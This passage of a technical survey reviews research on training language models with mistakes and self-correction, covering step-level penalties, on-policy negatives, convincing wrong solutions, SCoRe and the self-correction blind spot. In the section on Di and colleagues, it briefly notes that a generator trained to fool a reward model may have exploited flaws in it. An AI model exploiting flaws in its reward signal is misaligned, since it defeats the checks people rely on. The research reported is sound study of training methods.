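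Step-level training still helps newer models, but its advantage is smaller and less certain than it appeared from the 2024 figures. None of these 2026 experiments repeats the eightfold comparison, and their gains are over GRPO, a stronger baseline than the ordinary DPO that failed in 2024.

### Steps that act on the world

Many current models work as agents that search, run programs and use other tools, and their steps are harder to judge than a line of algebra. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives the example of a search query, whose value depends on results that are unknown until the search runs. The final outcome is also a poor guide to single steps, because a successful run can contain avoidable mistakes and a failed run can contain correct decisions (*SCOPE*, 2026).

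A simple program can locate mistakes such as banned phrases and tool calls that return errors. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.05 on only the tokens of a step whose tool call caused an error. Success on the whole task earns 1, and this outcome determines nearly all the remaining credit. FTPO penalises only the token that begins a banned phrase.

Recent methods use another model to find less obvious errors. In *MiRL* (2026), an error detector checks each step of an agent working in a computer terminal and flags those likely to lead to failure. A teacher model replaces a flagged step, and the agent continues from the corrected state, which can expose later errors that the first one would have hidden. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) asks a general-purpose model for the probability that each step made progress and adds the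 result to the usual advantage. The method needs no labelled steps, and the paper reports only a small overhead on household and shopping tasks. The title claims more than this evidence supports, because the penalty depends on another model's estimate, and the method doesn't use completions to test whether that estimate is right.

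## Whether a model's own mistakes teach more than other mistakes

A method that can locate errors still needs a supply of wrong answers. Developers can sample them from the model being trained, take them from a weaker or stronger model, copy them from a multiple-choice test, or have a model make them on purpose. Researchers have tried all of these, and their results seem to disagree, mostly because the comparisons change several things at once.

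### Own, likely and nearly correct

A mistake is the model's *own* if the model generated it during training. It is *likely* if the model currently gives it a high probability, whoever wrote it. It is *nearly correct* if it differs from a right answer in one or two respects. The model's answer of 484000 in the painting problem, where the right answer is 482000, has all three properties, but a mistake can have some of them without the others.

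| Wrong answer to the painting problem | Own | Likely | Nearly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484000, from the model itself | yes | yes | yes |
| 484000, from another model | no | yes | yes |
| "I cannot say", which the model writes for half of all such problems | yes | yes | no |
| Garbled symbols that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts | yes | no | no |
| 482001, from a stronger model that slipped on the last digit | no | no | yes |

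The same wrong solution produces the same DPO update whoever wrote it, because the gradient depends on the text of the two answers and the probabilities the model and its reference assign to them. The source of the mistakes matters because it determines which ones appear in the training data and how often. Sampling from the current model mostly supplies mistakes that model is likely to make, which avoids much of the damage caused by repeatedly penalising answers it would hardly ever give.

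The experiments mostly fit this view. For penalties, they show more benefit from choosing mistakes the model is likely to make than from choosing mistakes just because the model made them. They also give some support to penalising nearly correct answers. The clearest evidence for using a model's own mistakes comes from a system that had to continue after an error, where training used the errors as context. No study here independently varies whether mistakes are likely, the model's own, or nearly correct, so the ranking of these properties rests partly on the mathematics.

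### On-policy pairs

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems and on language models. Methods that sampled from the current model, or that lowered the probability of rejected answers, generally beat methods that did neither. Sampling helped most when the starting model rarely gave the best answers.

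*3D-Properties* (2024) compared four scenarios for DPO, with the chosen and rejected answers each either on-policy or off-policy. DPO worked best when both were on-policy. This result does not show what the model's own mistakes contribute, because the chosen answers were also on-policy, and a model learns more easily from correct answers in its own style. In later experiments by Pan and colleagues, the chosen answer's quality mattered far more than the rejected one's, which is a reason to suspect that the benefit came from the chosen answers.

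### Recovering from wrong passages

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, from October 2026, separates these effects better, in a system that finds documents rather than writing text. One test question is who voices the title character of the animated series in which Kuvira appears. The system has to find the pages on Kuvira, *The Legend of Korra* and Korra, in that order. At each step, a model with 0.6 billion parameters encodes the question and the passages found so far, then fetches the best match, so a wrong passage affects every later search.

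Training normally uses histories that contain only correct passages. In the on-policy version, the current model runs on the training questions before every pass through the data, and the histories it produces replace half of the training set. The target is always the earliest correct passage still missing. Each trained model then received the same 3,403 histories, and the test measured how often it fetched a missing correct passage next.

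| Wrong passages already in the history | Trained on correct histories | Half from the model, collected once | Half from the model, refreshed every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

The doubling in the last row is partly due to the choice of test histories. These came from the model trained on correct histories, so they contain the situations in which that model had gone wrong. On histories from the on-policy model, success after two or more wrong passages rose only from 20.0 to 24.2 percent.

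Training on wrong passages helped even when the mistakes were not the model's own. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four passages, a model trained on correct histories had all the needed passages in its top five results for 44.6 percent of questions. Inserting related but wrong passages into those histories raised this to 47.9 percent. Using histories the model had produced gave 48.4 percent when they were collected once and 50.5 percent when they were refreshed every pass. Drawing a new sample from the original collection every pass gave only 47.0 percent, so the gain from refreshing came from keeping the histories current as the model changed.

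Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Over five other runs, the refreshed version averaged 49.3 percent, so its lead may be smaller than it looks. But refreshing also raised scores on longer questions from two other collections by 5.3 and 6.4 points.

Most of the gain came from including the wrong passages in the context rather than using them as negative examples. The loss also pushes the query away from a set of irrelevant passages, and this set normally depends on the history. When every history for a question used the same set, the gain over training on correct histories fell from 5.9 points to 3.8. It makes sense that a model's own mistakes would be useful here, because they resemble the situations it will later have to continue from.

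### Near misses in multiple-choice questions

Hamdan and Yuret changed how plausible the wrong answers were, using none that the model had written. They paired the copy of Mistral-7B that they had trained on right answers to science questions with a second copy, trained on wrong answers to the same questions. Both copies learned by ordinary imitation. The wrong answers worked as negative examples only at test time, when a program scored each option $a$ for a question $q$ by

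$$\log p_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

and picked the highest. An option therefore lost points if the copy trained on wrong answers gave it a high probability.

Together, the two copies answered 81.2 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 66 percent for the copy trained on right answers alone. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Replacing the copy trained on right answers with the untrained model gave similar results. A hundred wrong answers to other questions can't contain the facts needed for the test, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that most of those facts were already in the model.

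They then compared three kinds of wrong answer. When the question asks which substance is a compound, a near miss is "salt water", one of the question's own options. A less plausible answer is "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong option from another science question. An unrelated answer is "is playing the piano", from a test about everyday scenes. Near misses worked best, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70 percent. This may be because a copy trained on unrelated answers mainly learns how common a phrase is, whatever the question, so subtracting its score would correct a bias towards common phrases.

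This is good evidence that plausibility matters, but it doesn't show whether the near misses helped because they were nearly correct or because the model tended to find them probable. The near misses also came from the same kind of source as the wrong options in the test, so the second copy could have learned how examiners word wrong options. That can't be the whole explanation, because wrong options from other science questions are worded the same way and helped less. The pair of copies also only ranks given options, and Hamdan and Yuret note that it can't easily be used to write answers.

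### Wrong solutions trained to convince

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausibility on written solutions to mathematics problems. They used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write wrong solutions that look right. The reward for a solution $y$ was

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{RM}}(y) + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{CoT}}(y) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{CoT}}(y) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is bad} \end{cases}$$

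Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ comes from a reward model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and $r_{\text{CoT}}$ from a judge model that checks whether the reasoning is relevant and coherent. The penalty for bad format stops the generator from earning the reward by leaving out the answer.

The generator's solutions then served as rejected answers in DPO for three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen answers were each model's own correct solutions. The table gives the average over seven tests, five in mathematics and two in science.

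| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Wrong answers from ordinary sampling | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| From a generator trained with a judge model only | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| From the generator with the full reward | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Di and colleagues print lower averages than these because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Their abstract also reports an average gain of 2.03 percent over reinforcement learning, but the table shows gains of only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which are small enough to be due to chance.

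The lead over ordinary wrong answers is larger, at 0.9 to 5.0 points, mainly because training on ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse. The 3B model's score on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fell from 32 to 21 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than a loss of knowledge. Training on the convincing solutions helped little in this experiment, but it didn't harm the models as training on other wrong answers did.

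Di and colleagues ran a better test of plausibility by changing only the generator's reward. Without prior reinforcement learning, DPO with the convincing wrong solutions as rejected examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 34.5. When they removed the reward model's score from the generator's reward, the average was 32.3, below the starting point. When they stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong, the average fell to 27.0, probably because many of the rejected solutions were then correct.

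However, a convincing solution is not necessarily nearly correct. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong solution at 3.34 and the correct one at 3.21, but the generator had learned to raise this score and may have exploited flaws in it. Another model classified the errors and attributed most of those in the convincing solutions to false facts or misapplied theorems. A solution can rely on a false theorem from its first line and still read well. The reward also doesn't favour errors that the model in training would make, so that model may never make some of the convincing errors.

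### Failures of a stronger model

The most direct evidence against the idea that a model's own mistakes teach more than others comes from *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B hard problems together with a failed solution, and told it to learn from the solution while avoiding its errors. Failed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised accuracy the most over solving the same problems unaided, and the gain grew during training. Qwen's own failed solutions helped only a little. Those of a weaker model lowered accuracy, as did DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions to different problems.

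One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed correct for longer before going wrong, as measured by a step-scoring model. Both the correct opening and the part containing the error contributed to the gain. When Bi and colleagues shuffled the solution or showed only its final answer, the model did worse than with no help.

None of this training penalises the failed solutions, so the experiment tests whether reading them helps a model, not whether penalising them does. A model could have written its own failed solution anyway, so reading it adds little. Yang and colleagues had similarly found that a model given the correct openings of its own failed solutions solved no more hard problems than it did from scratch. DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions contain correct steps that the smaller model might not find, so they are more like partial help than negative examples.

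Some of the solutions that Bi and colleagues treated as failures may be correct. They kept the solutions that an automatic checker marked wrong, and such checkers also reject many correct answers. One of their examples asks which number gives a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 20, which DeepSeek-R1 would rarely get wrong. If the set includes correct solutions in the wrong format, part of the gain comes from showing the model correct answers.

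At the start of training in *ReflectRL*, half of the model's attempts at each problem had a failed solution in the prompt, and this share fell gradually to zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 37.0 percent under ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 7.1 to 13.6 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 3.9 percent. But the untrained Llama scored only 13.4 percent on MATH-500, where Di and colleagues measured 42.6 percent for the same model. The settings in *ReflectRL* evidently suited Llama badly, so some of its improvement may come from learning the required format.

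### Mistakes made on purpose

A developer can also ask a model to reason badly and train it away from the result. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, do this without any correct answers:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It reads its solution and writes an instruction describing a careless student who would go wrong at a weak point in that solution.
3. Two frozen copies of the original model compute the probability of every token in the solution. One sees the careless instruction and the other does not.
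4. Training penalises the tokens that the careless instruction made more likely.

The careless copy never writes anything. The penalised tokens come from the model's normal solution, so they are its own, and the careless copy is the labeller. If $p_{\text{neg}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of a token with and without the instruction, and $p$ is its probability under the model in training, the penalty is

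$$\frac{G}{2 - p}, \qquad G = \max(0,\; p_{\text{neg}} - p_{\text{ref}})$$

If the instruction raised the probability of the wrong "4" in 484000 from 0.5 to 0.7, $G$ would be 0.2. Tokens get no penalty if the instruction doesn't make them more likely. The push on a token's logit is $G\,p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which is weak for rare and near-certain tokens and strongest at $p = 2/3$. Training collapsed without a further term that keeps the model close to its original state.

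On seven mathematics tests, the method raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode switched off. These gains are large for a method that trains without an answer key. Training each model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution raised accuracy by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points, respectively.

These results are weak evidence that deliberate mistakes teach the model anything, because replacing the careless instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article, which describes no error in reasoning, also worked competitively. Pei and colleagues found that with careless instructions, the average value of $G$ was 3.4 to 3.5 times as high for style words as for words that carry the mathematics. With Wikipedia articles, it was 2.6 times as high. In both cases, much of the penalty probably fell on wording.

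The formula suggests why the source of $G$ may not matter much. Penalising the $\log p$ of everything a model samples has no effect on average, but this penalty lowers the probability of the model's most likely answer even when $G$ carries no information about quality. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $G$ is 1 for all of them. Averaged over the model's samples, the logits change by about −0.053, +0.034 and +0.019. A more even distribution could encourage the model to consider alternatives. Words such as "wait", which signal reconsideration, rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per answer in the 4B model. As in the earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training may have brought out an ability that the model normally uses in thinking mode.

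The solutions had to be recent. Instructions based on the current model's solutions raised scores by 7.8 points over four tests, compared with 7.3 for instructions based on the question alone. Instructions based on solutions collected before training did worse, which Pei and colleagues attribute to the solutions being out of date.

*Self-NPO* (2025) applies a related idea to image generators. These models often make two predictions at each step, one to move towards and one to move away from, and exaggerate the difference between them. *Self-NPO* trains a copy of the generator on the generator's own images, which makes the copy slightly worse, and then uses the copy to make the prediction to move away from. As in Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, the bad model stays separate and its output is subtracted during use. Nobody has to label any images as bad, so the method rests on the assumption that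 whatever distinguishes the weakened copy from the original is worth avoiding.

### The share and age of wrong answers

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, published in October 2026, train on another model's solutions and the model's own together. Their method, CBPO, gives every answer a fixed target probability and penalises the squared distance from it:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log Z\right]^2$$

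The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 for an unreadable one, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The constant $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over 24 answers that the original model wrote to the same problem. If six of those were correct and the rest wrong but readable, the target probability is about 3.9 times the original for a correct answer and about 0.04 times for a wrong one. If a wrong answer's probability falls below its target, training raises it again. This limit makes it safer to reuse mistakes that the model no longer makes.

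In their main comparison of negatives, Cheng and colleagues paired each problem with three solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and varied how many of the three were wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on these solutions and on its own answers. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Wrong solutions out of three | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
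|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.5 | 66.8 |
| 1 | 44.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 65.5 |

Rows with more wrong solutions have fewer right ones, so the decline after the first row with a wrong solution doesn't show that extra mistakes do harm. Each row also comes from a single run. In a separate comparison over five runs, adding one wrong solution to two right ones raised average accuracy by 0.3 points and the share of problems solved at least once by 1.4 points. So another model's mistakes helped somewhat, even though the model being trained was also learning from its own.

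Keeping all of the model's earlier answers, right and wrong, instead of only the latest round raised average accuracy from 43.1 to 44.6 percent. This seems to contradict the retrieval study and negative self-distillation, where old material worked less well. The fixed target probably explains the difference, because an old answer stops affecting training once its probability matches the target. Among answers more than 16 versions old, reusing those furthest from their targets worked better than sampling evenly by age, and reusing those closest to their targets worked worse. An old mistake can therefore remain useful as long as the current model gives it too much probability.

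## Training a model to notice and repair its own errors

Most of the methods so far try to prevent mistakes. Developers can also train a model to recover from them, which addresses exposure bias directly. The mistake stays in the text, and training raises the probability of a correction that follows it, such as "Wait, 480,000 plus 2,000 is 482,000" after the wrong price of the painting.

### What the loss should cover

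Suppose a training text reads, "The painting cost 484000. Wait, 480,000 plus 2,000 is 482,000." Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the text, including the wrong digit. In the earlier example, the model gives the wrong "4" a probability of 0.5, the right "2" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. One full step of fine-tuning on this text raises the logit of "4" by 0.5 and lowers the logits of the other two by 0.4 and 0.1. The probability of the mistake rises from 0.5 to about 0.70, so the model learns to make the error as well as to correct it.

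The usual remedy is to multiply each token's loss by a mask $m_t$:

$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mask is 0 for the mistaken tokens and 1 for the correction. The wrong digit is still part of $y_{<t}$ when the model predicts "Wait", so the model learns what to write after the mistake without learning to make it. The mask does not make the mistake less likely, which takes a separate penalty or other examples in which the sum is right the first time.

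Masking a whole failed attempt also discards its correct steps, and in one early experiment it was not the best choice.

### TriPosT

In 2023, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, trained the small model LLaMA-7B on corrections of its own attempts. Their method, TriPosT, has four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem.
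2. For each wrong attempt, a script or a larger model identifies the first faulty step and explains the error.
3. Codex, a larger model from OpenAI, writes a new attempt based on this feedback. The program keeps it only if the answer is right.
4. The small model trains on its failed attempts with the feedback and corrections, and on attempts that were right the first time.

They repeated this for three rounds, so the later rounds used mistakes from a recent version of the model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four kinds of puzzle.

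| Training data | Arithmetic | Word sorting | Dates | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 16.8 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 45.8 |
| Also corrections of a larger model's mistakes | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.7 | 41.7 |
| TriPosT | 22.5 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 48.4 |
| TriPosT, without fixing the share of corrections | 24.3 | 30.3 | 68.8 | 57.0 |

A small model, LLaMA, improved when trained on corrections of its own mistakes but got worse when trained on corrections of mistakes by Codex, a larger model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of mistakes the two models make. LLaMA often miscopied or miscalculated, whereas Codex made subtler mistakes, such as failing to switch a sign when it reordered a sum. However, their training method, TriPosT, also used LLaMA's own correct attempts, which may account for part of the gain.

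Little of the gain came from repairing errors while answering. Self-correction accounted for only 1.7 percentage points of the model's 22.5 percent accuracy on arithmetic and 8.9 points of its 48.4 percent accuracy on logical deduction. In the standard version, corrections made up 43 percent of the training data. When Yu and colleagues instead let the model's error rate determine this share, the trained model almost never tried to correct itself, yet it solved more problems of every kind. When they raised the share to 70 percent, the model revised its answers far more often, and accuracy on arithmetic fell to 18.7 percent. Many of the revisions failed, and some changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

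Yu and colleagues also tried masking the first attempt, but this worked less well than keeping it in the loss and giving the feedback and the correction 1.5 times the weight. One possible reason is that the data also included the model's correct attempts, which may have partly cancelled the push towards its mistakes. Training on everything a model samples, right and wrong in their natural proportions, has no effect on average, for the same reason that penalising everything has none. In a dataset of only corrected mistakes, nothing cancels the push towards mistakes, so the mask matters more.

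### What prompting could do by 2024

TriPosT relied on a larger model or a script to find the errors. Some researchers reported that large models could improve their answers when a prompt just told them to check their work, but others found that this did not help or made the answers worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work published up to May 2024 and traced much of the disagreement to how the experiments were set up. Some studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which hid the cases where a revision would have spoiled a right answer. Others used a poor prompt for the first answer and a better one for the revision.

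After setting such studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time.

Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been fine-tuned on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. Models could generally repair an error once they had good feedback, so the main difficulty was producing it. Kamoi and colleagues add that revising an answer takes extra computation, so researchers should compare it with other uses of the same computation, such as taking a majority vote over several answers.

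### SCoRe

Later in 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. SCoRe trains a model to correct itself without a larger model or written feedback. The model answers a problem, reads a fixed instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. During training, an answer checker scores both answers, but the model never sees whether its first answer was right.

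Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on collected examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, but this failed in two ways. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the collection, which differed from the ones it made after training. It also tended to write the best first answer it could and then repeat it with little change. SCoRe addresses the first problem by sampling first attempts from the current model throughout training, and the second by dividing training into two stages.

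The first stage rewards only the second answer $y_2$, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer $y_1$ close to what the original model would write:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y_2)\bigr] - \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\bigr)$$

The model can then earn more reward only by learning to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for the change between them:

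$$\alpha\,\bigl(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\bigr)$$

The bonus is positive if the revision corrects a wrong answer, negative if it makes a right answer wrong, and zero if both answers are right or both are wrong.

The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems, as percentages of all problems.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
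|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

On MATH, revising lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. The model mainly learned to leave correct answers alone. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The model still failed to repair most of its wrong first answers, though the share it repaired rose from about 10 to 15 percent, since there were fewer of them after training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the gain from revising rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

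### The same error from the model and from a user

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same error, such as 3 given as the answer to 1 + 1, in two places. In one condition, the model continues a reply of its own that already contains the error. In the other, the user's message contains the error in the same words, and the model writes a new reply.

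Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2 percent of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when the error was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, was therefore 97 percent.

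The benchmark has three parts. The first has 286 trivial questions with obviously wrong answers. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems, with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into each solution. The third has 448 harder problems with errors that a language model actually made. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

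| | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. Tsui also tested four of these models on logic and object-tracking puzzles, where the blind spot averaged 62.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that Anthropic released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent on the main benchmark. The models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, corrected 0.4 percent.

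The conditions differed in the position of the error as well as its source. When the error is in the model's own reply, that reply has already reached an answer, so the most likely continuation may be to stop. An error in a user's message calls for a new reply, in which the model can work through the problem again. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the error's source from that of its position.

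### Errors the models really made

The planted errors are off-policy, so a model might never make some of them itself. Tsui chose them because a model that corrects the error in a user's message has shown that it knows enough to correct it. As a check, Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the dataset.

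These figures are not directly comparable with the 64.5 percent. The blind spot is measured against the errors a model corrects when they come from a user, while the new figures are shares of all the errors the model had missed, including those it could not have corrected in either its own output or a user's message. Tsui treats them as a lower bound on the share of missed errors that the models knew enough to catch. Even as a lower bound, they may be slightly too high, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck. For these small models, there is firm evidence of a blind spot for only a small part of their real mistakes, and the rest could reflect a lack of knowledge.

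### Why Tsui calls the ability latent

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words contain no information about the problem, and the model's parameters stayed the same, so the model must already have had the ability to correct the error. This is why Tsui calls the ability latent.

"Wait" is still a hint, though, because it always came after an error in this benchmark. The results therefore cannot show how often the word would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. In the SCoRe experiment, the untrained Gemini model lost 11 points this way when instructed to look for errors.

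Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 of them in one and 170 in the other. Those examples are much longer, and "But" has many other uses, so the counts overstate the difference in corrections.

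Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 texts written by reasoning models, more than 98 percent of which were not about mathematics. Training raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 1.9 to 36.3 percent when the error was in its own reply, but lowered it from 65.2 to 55.6 percent when the error was in the user's message. Across the three parts of the benchmark, the blind spot (how much worse the model is at correcting its own errors than a user's) shrank by 76 percent. A small part of this came from the model getting worse at correcting users.

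Tsui also looked for the cause inside the network. Let $h_{\text{own}}$ and $h_{\text{user}}$ be the network's internal state at the last token of the error in the two conditions. The average difference over many problems is a vector

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{(i)}_{\text{own}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\bigr)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ makes the state after the model's own error more like the state after a user's error. Subtracting three times $d$ at one layer raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. A vector computed from the school problems also helped Llama on the other two parts of the benchmark. Adding "Wait" hardly moves the state in this direction, so the word must work in some other way.

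### A spectral account of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical explanation. They describe how a small change in the network's state $h$ carries over from each token to the next by a matrix $J_t = \partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$, and multiply these matrices over $T$ tokens:

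$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$$

The *spectral radius* $\rho$ of this product is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If $\rho$ is below 1, repeated application of $F_T$ makes a disturbance die out, and if it is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction exactly when its relative effect on the state, $\kappa$, satisfies

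$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The second claim fails when $\rho \ge 1$, which by the first claim is the only case in which a blind spot exists. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so any word with an effect would pass the test. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous there. Their calculation for "Wait" uses $\rho = 0.95$, so by the first claim there is no blind spot to repair. The proof also derives that $\kappa$ must be *below* the threshold, then reverses the inequality without a valid reason.

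The first claim also has problems. A user's wrong sum and the same wrong sum from the model consist of the same tokens and pass through the same layers, so $F_T$ doesn't explain why only one of them would go uncorrected. The formula also treats the state at each token as the previous token's state plus a change. In a transformer, the type of network these models use, states add up this way from layer to layer, but information passes between tokens through attention.

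The reported measurements are also inconclusive. One table gives a blind spot of 64.5 percent without any intervention and attributes it to four models, but this figure is Tsui's average for 14 other models. Another table lists the four models separately, with blind spots of 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4 percent, which average about 36. Tsui had already found the pattern in these four figures, in which the blind spot is large in models fine-tuned on examples and small in reasoning models. The spectral account is therefore poorly supported, and the explanation based on training data has much better evidence.

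### Whether reinforcement learning closes the gap

Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and sometimes a negative one. One of them, QwQ-32B, began its continuation with "Wait" on 73 percent of the school problems. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker can reward self-correction without any examples of it, because a solution that recovers from an error earns the same reward as one that never made it.

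The effect depends on how the model is used. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark.

| | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, then "Wait" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

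DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are separate models, but each Qwen3 row compares the same model with thinking mode off and on. The Qwen3 models' training included reinforcement learning, and the gap remained when they answered with thinking mode off.

A model can also learn the habit without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. Two Llama models trained to imitate 600,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had a blind spot 84.1 percent smaller on average than the Llama models Tsui compared them with. But the smaller of the two still had a blind spot of 49 percent on the trivial questions. The habit seems to depend on whether training, by imitation or by reward, includes text in which a model finds and corrects an error. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

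A model with a blind spot of zero corrects its own errors as often as a user's, but it may still miss many of both. On the harder mathematics problems, the larger of the two Llama models reached the right answer 65.6 percent of the time after its own error and 62.5 percent after a user's, so it left about a third of the errors uncorrected in either case.

### Rejecting a step before it becomes context

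A model could discard a bad step before writing anything more, instead of correcting it later. Xiong, Liu and colleagues tested this on three reasoning models in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (October 2026). The model writes up to 2,048 tokens, and a *gate* then accepts or rejects them. If the gate rejects them, the model writes a new version from the same point.

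Xiong and colleagues find bad steps for training the gate by sampling completions after each step to estimate the chance of success, as Setlur and colleagues did in 2024. But in long solutions, the change from one step to the next is usually too small to measure. Reliably detecting a drop of 0.05 can take about 1,600 completions from before the step and another 1,600 from after it. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.89 to 0.19, though no single step showed a statistically clear drop.

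Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each step with the start of the solution. If $\hat V_0$ is the estimated chance of success at the start and $\hat V_t$ the estimate after step $t$, a solution crosses the line when

$$\hat V_t \le 0.7\,\hat V_0$$

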